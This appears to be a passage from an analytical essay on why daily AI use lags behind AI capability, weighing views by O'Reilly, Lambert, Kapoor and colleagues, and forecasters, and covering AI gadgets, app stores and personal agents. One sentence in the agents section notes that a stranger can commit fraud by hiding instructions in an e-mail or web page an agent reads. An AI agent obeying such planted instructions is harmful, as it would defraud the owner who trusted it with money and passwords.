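Amazon may be a poor example of an everyday use. In 2000, American internet users were far more likely to send an e-mail on a typical day than to buy something online. Shopping gave O'Reilly's friend a reason to buy a computer, but she probably didn't use it for that most days. A killer app in his sense is a reason to buy a product, but people can start using a chatbot without buying anything.

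Chatbots also do more on their own than browsers do. Mosaic was useless without websites, whereas ChatGPT can tutor a student or rewrite a letter within a minute of someone signing up. A company that builds a tutoring service on a language model therefore has to compete with the chatbot itself. O'Reilly's argument is more convincing for jobs that need something the chatbot lacks, such as a stock of goods, a hospital's records or a licence to move money.

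He also thinks people quickly take a real killer app for granted. If so, surveys could miss it, since some people aren't sure whether they read AI summaries in search results.

Evans had also raised the possibility that a chatbot is the right design only for some people and some purposes, and that most people will use AI through features in other products. In that case, nobody would need to invent an iPhone for AI. Products such as search engines and bank apps would improve, and the share of adults who open a chatbot each day would be a poor measure of how many use AI. This is plausible for search because many people read AI summaries, though Pew did not ask how much the summaries had changed what readers do.

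### Few new things to hold

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks most people use AI lightly because it has given them little. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026), he describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding and finding how easily he could have gone without thinking about AI. He used it for searches and to make the seating chart. For most people, he writes, the benefits are small, such as amusing pictures and better search results, and their food, transport and family life have barely changed. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes and cooking pots, and later bicycles, indoor plumbing and better lighting.

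Lambert makes an exception for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy. He thinks AI is already as fundamental as electricity there, or soon will be. For everyone else, he expects a slow process that will take about fifty years and is now in its first five. He thinks the average American's daily life may look very similar at the end of it.

Lambert relies on one wedding, which is a small sample, and AI is more than the "rounding error" he calls it if a quarter of adults use it every day. People also form daily habits around things they can't hold, as they did with e-mail and texting. Lambert's underlying question is how much people gain from AI. That is different from how often they use it, because someone might consult a chatbot every day and be only slightly better off.

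His own historical evidence also weakens the contrast he draws between the present and earlier revolutions, though it supports his fifty-year timetable. He cites "Engels' pause", the period from 1790 to 1840 when British output per person grew rapidly but working-class wages stagnated. Ordinary people in the first industrial revolution also waited decades for much of the benefit.

If Lambert is right, a better interface will not do much for people with few occasions to use AI.

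### Organisations that have to change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. They sort opinion by how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously that person takes the obstacles in its way. They think many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and assume that superintelligence would remove the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and his co-authors take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

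Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Sceptics often end their argument there, while Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by allowing more of it in computer simulations. The newer piece goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity, because it treats some of the delay as something people can shorten.

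They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Their argument fits what happened in factories, where owners had to rearrange the building to benefit from electric motors, but it explains less about use at home. Nobody needs a regulator's approval to ask a chatbot for a recipe, and most of the non-users in Pew's survey said they weren't interested. Institutions matter more for everyday uses that involve money, medicine or the law. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice.

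### Whether fast progress makes old timetables useless

All these views take their timescales from older technologies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to improve so fast that such precedents may not apply. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

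They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and everyday use takes further steps. One could argue that an AI able to do any office job could also reorganise the office, whereas an electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory. The AI could also design the consumer product that Altman thinks is missing. On this argument, it would adapt to people's habits without requiring them to change.

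The last step of the argument is weak. A company might adopt such an AI within months to save money, but a retired person who sees no use for a chatbot would have no more use for one that was better at science. People also have to trust an assistant before they let it handle their errands, and they may take longer to trust a more powerful one.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Readers can use the comparison to check how closely capability and use have moved together.

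| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
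| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on the economy and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The task lengths are how long the work would take a skilled person.

Forecasters underestimated almost everything on the list, but their errors were much larger for capability. Todd had expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Use of AI at work exceeded expectations by less than two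 percentage points, and people who predicted little change in the wider economy were right.

The FRED Blog's figures on working hours also show AI's use growing more slowly than its abilities. AI's FrontierMath score rose from 40 to 94 percent between the end of 2025 and September 2026. People used AI in 6.3 percent of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, little more than Todd's 5.7 percent if the two measures are comparable. Todd has forecast 12 percent by 2027. At the average pace since late 2024, the share would be only about 8 percent at the end of that year, so use would have to grow considerably faster to meet his forecast. It may, because hardly any jobs involve the research mathematics that FrontierMath tests, and the agents that can do a day's office work are new.

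Revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use AI in daily life. If 2.9 percent of American adults pay $20 to $30 a month for a chatbot, as the card records suggest, they spend perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Most of the $100 billion must therefore come from businesses and customers abroad. A company whose programmers run agents all day can add more revenue than thousands of households without changing how many people use AI.

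### Attempts to supply the missing product

Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024. Owners clipped it to their clothes, spoke to it, and read short replies that a small laser projected onto their palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and in February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million and Humane switched the pins off. Rabbit's R1, a $199 orange box released in spring 2024, was supposed to operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only a few. Press reports in September 2024 suggested that about 5,000 of some 100,000 buyers used it on a given day. Rabbit has since rebuilt its software.

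Both companies already held the view Altman later stated, that AI needed a new kind of device. But buyers already had phones with screens and free chatbots, which did nearly everything the gadgets did. The failures show that a new device is not enough, but they are weak evidence against a well-made one, since many smartphones also failed before 2007.

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, who had led the design of the iPhone, for about $6.5 billion. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, describes the first product as a portable speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves. *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI still planned to show the device that year and sell it in 2027, despite a lawsuit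 in which Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The most prominent attempt at an iPhone for AI has therefore not yet gone on sale to the public.

*OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's hardware plans, gives an expected price of $200 to $300 for a speaker with a camera. It notes that companies have sold screenless speakers for almost ten years, and that most ended up being used as alarm clocks and for weather reports. Those speakers could only listen, and responded only when someone spoke to them. A speaker with a camera could notice what is happening in a room and speak first. But its owners would have to accept a device that turns to look around their home, and many people disliked Google Glass, which was much less intrusive.

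OpenAI is also working on a phone, which suppliers may start producing in the first half of 2027. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it to be organised around an agent that follows what the owner is doing, rather than around separate apps. He argues that only a phone can track where its owner is, what they are doing and whom they are talking to. That would address Altman's complaint about missing context, although Apple and Google already have the same information on phones that run their software.

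In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use the owner's messages and calendar and act inside apps. It postponed the main features in March 2025, and in January 2026 said it would build the next Siri on Google's Gemini models. Google has been replacing the older assistant on Android phones with Gemini. Such an assistant could reach most adults through a software update, with nothing to buy. Apple's delay weakens the claim that all the technical pieces already existed, since the company had a product idea and a huge number of phones but still could not make the features reliable enough to release on time.

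**App stores.** OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, when users had already made more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT. Most were ordinary ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, so a user could often get much the same result by typing a longer request. In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps that run inside a conversation, such as Spotify and Zillow. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* covers the launch, along with Instant Checkout, a way to buy things without leaving the chat. These apps offer things the model lacks, such as a music catalogue or home listings. But their makers already have apps on the same phone, whereas Apple's App Store gave many developers their first practical way to reach phone owners. Amazon's Alexa had earlier gained more than 100,000 skills, or voice apps, without changing what most people asked their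 speakers to do.

In February 2026, Willison (2026) described a new category of personal agents called "claws", after a program named OpenClaw. They usually run on the owner's own computer, take instructions through messaging apps, and can carry out tasks on a schedule as well as on request. An owner might message the agent to ask for a dentist's appointment, and it would check the calendar, contact the dentist and reply with a time.

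Agents could change how often people use AI, because they can message users first. In an experiment by Oulasvirta and colleagues, live information made people check their phones more often. An agent that reports on a delivery, a bill and a child's school timetable would give its user similar reasons to look.

An agent also needs more complements than a chatbot. The owner has to share passwords and give the agent permission to spend money. Shops and banks have to accept software as a customer, and somebody has to pay when it orders the wrong thing. A stranger can also commit fraud by hiding instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads.

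Even the companies that make AI were recently far from relying on agents in this way. Altman has described a replacement for office software in which his agent and a colleague's settle most matters and consult their owners only when necessary. When Tyler Cowen asked how close OpenAI was to having this internally, he replied "Very far" (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Since then agents have moved beyond enthusiasts. O'Reilly names Hermes, Dots and Muse as personal agents that might yet become AI's killer app, and *This Week in AI* (Stathopoulos and Smith, December 4, 2026) listed the entry of autonomous agents into everyday commerce among the week's main developments. Neither source measures how many people use such agents.

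### Observations that would count against each view

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Habits need time | Daily chatbot use stays near a quarter of adults until 2029, and occasional users remain occasional |
| A product is missing (Altman) | Most adults come to use AI daily through much the same chat boxes as today |
| Others will build the decisive uses (O'Reilly) | In 2030 most people's AI use still takes place in the AI companies' own chatbots |
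| AI will arrive as features (Evans's third possibility) | People with good AI in their search engine and phone still open a separate chatbot more often each year |
| AI offers most people too little (Lambert) | Daily use becomes common among retired people and manual workers with no new goods or services to explain it |
| Organisations set the pace (Kapoor and colleagues) | The share of work hours with AI doubles within a year in most occupations, while firms keep their old structure and rules |
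| Fast progress overturns old timetables | AI can do all white-collar work, yet three years later the use of AI is still growing at its earlier pace |

A rise in daily use would not settle much by itself. If chatbots kept pace with smartphones over the next year, supporters of nearly every view in the table could cite that as evidence for their position.

The pattern of the rise would be more informative. If people mainly need time, use should grow steadily among those who already have the product. If they need a better product, use should jump when one appears. So far there is some evidence of both. Image requests and the use of "thinking" models jumped when OpenAI changed ChatGPT, while the share of working-age Americans who used AI outside work in the past week rose quarter after quarter.

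AI companies release new models every few weeks, so almost nobody has used an unchanged chatbot for long enough to show how time alone affects use. The companies could find out by keeping a random group of users on an old version for a year and comparing how often they came back with how often other users did.
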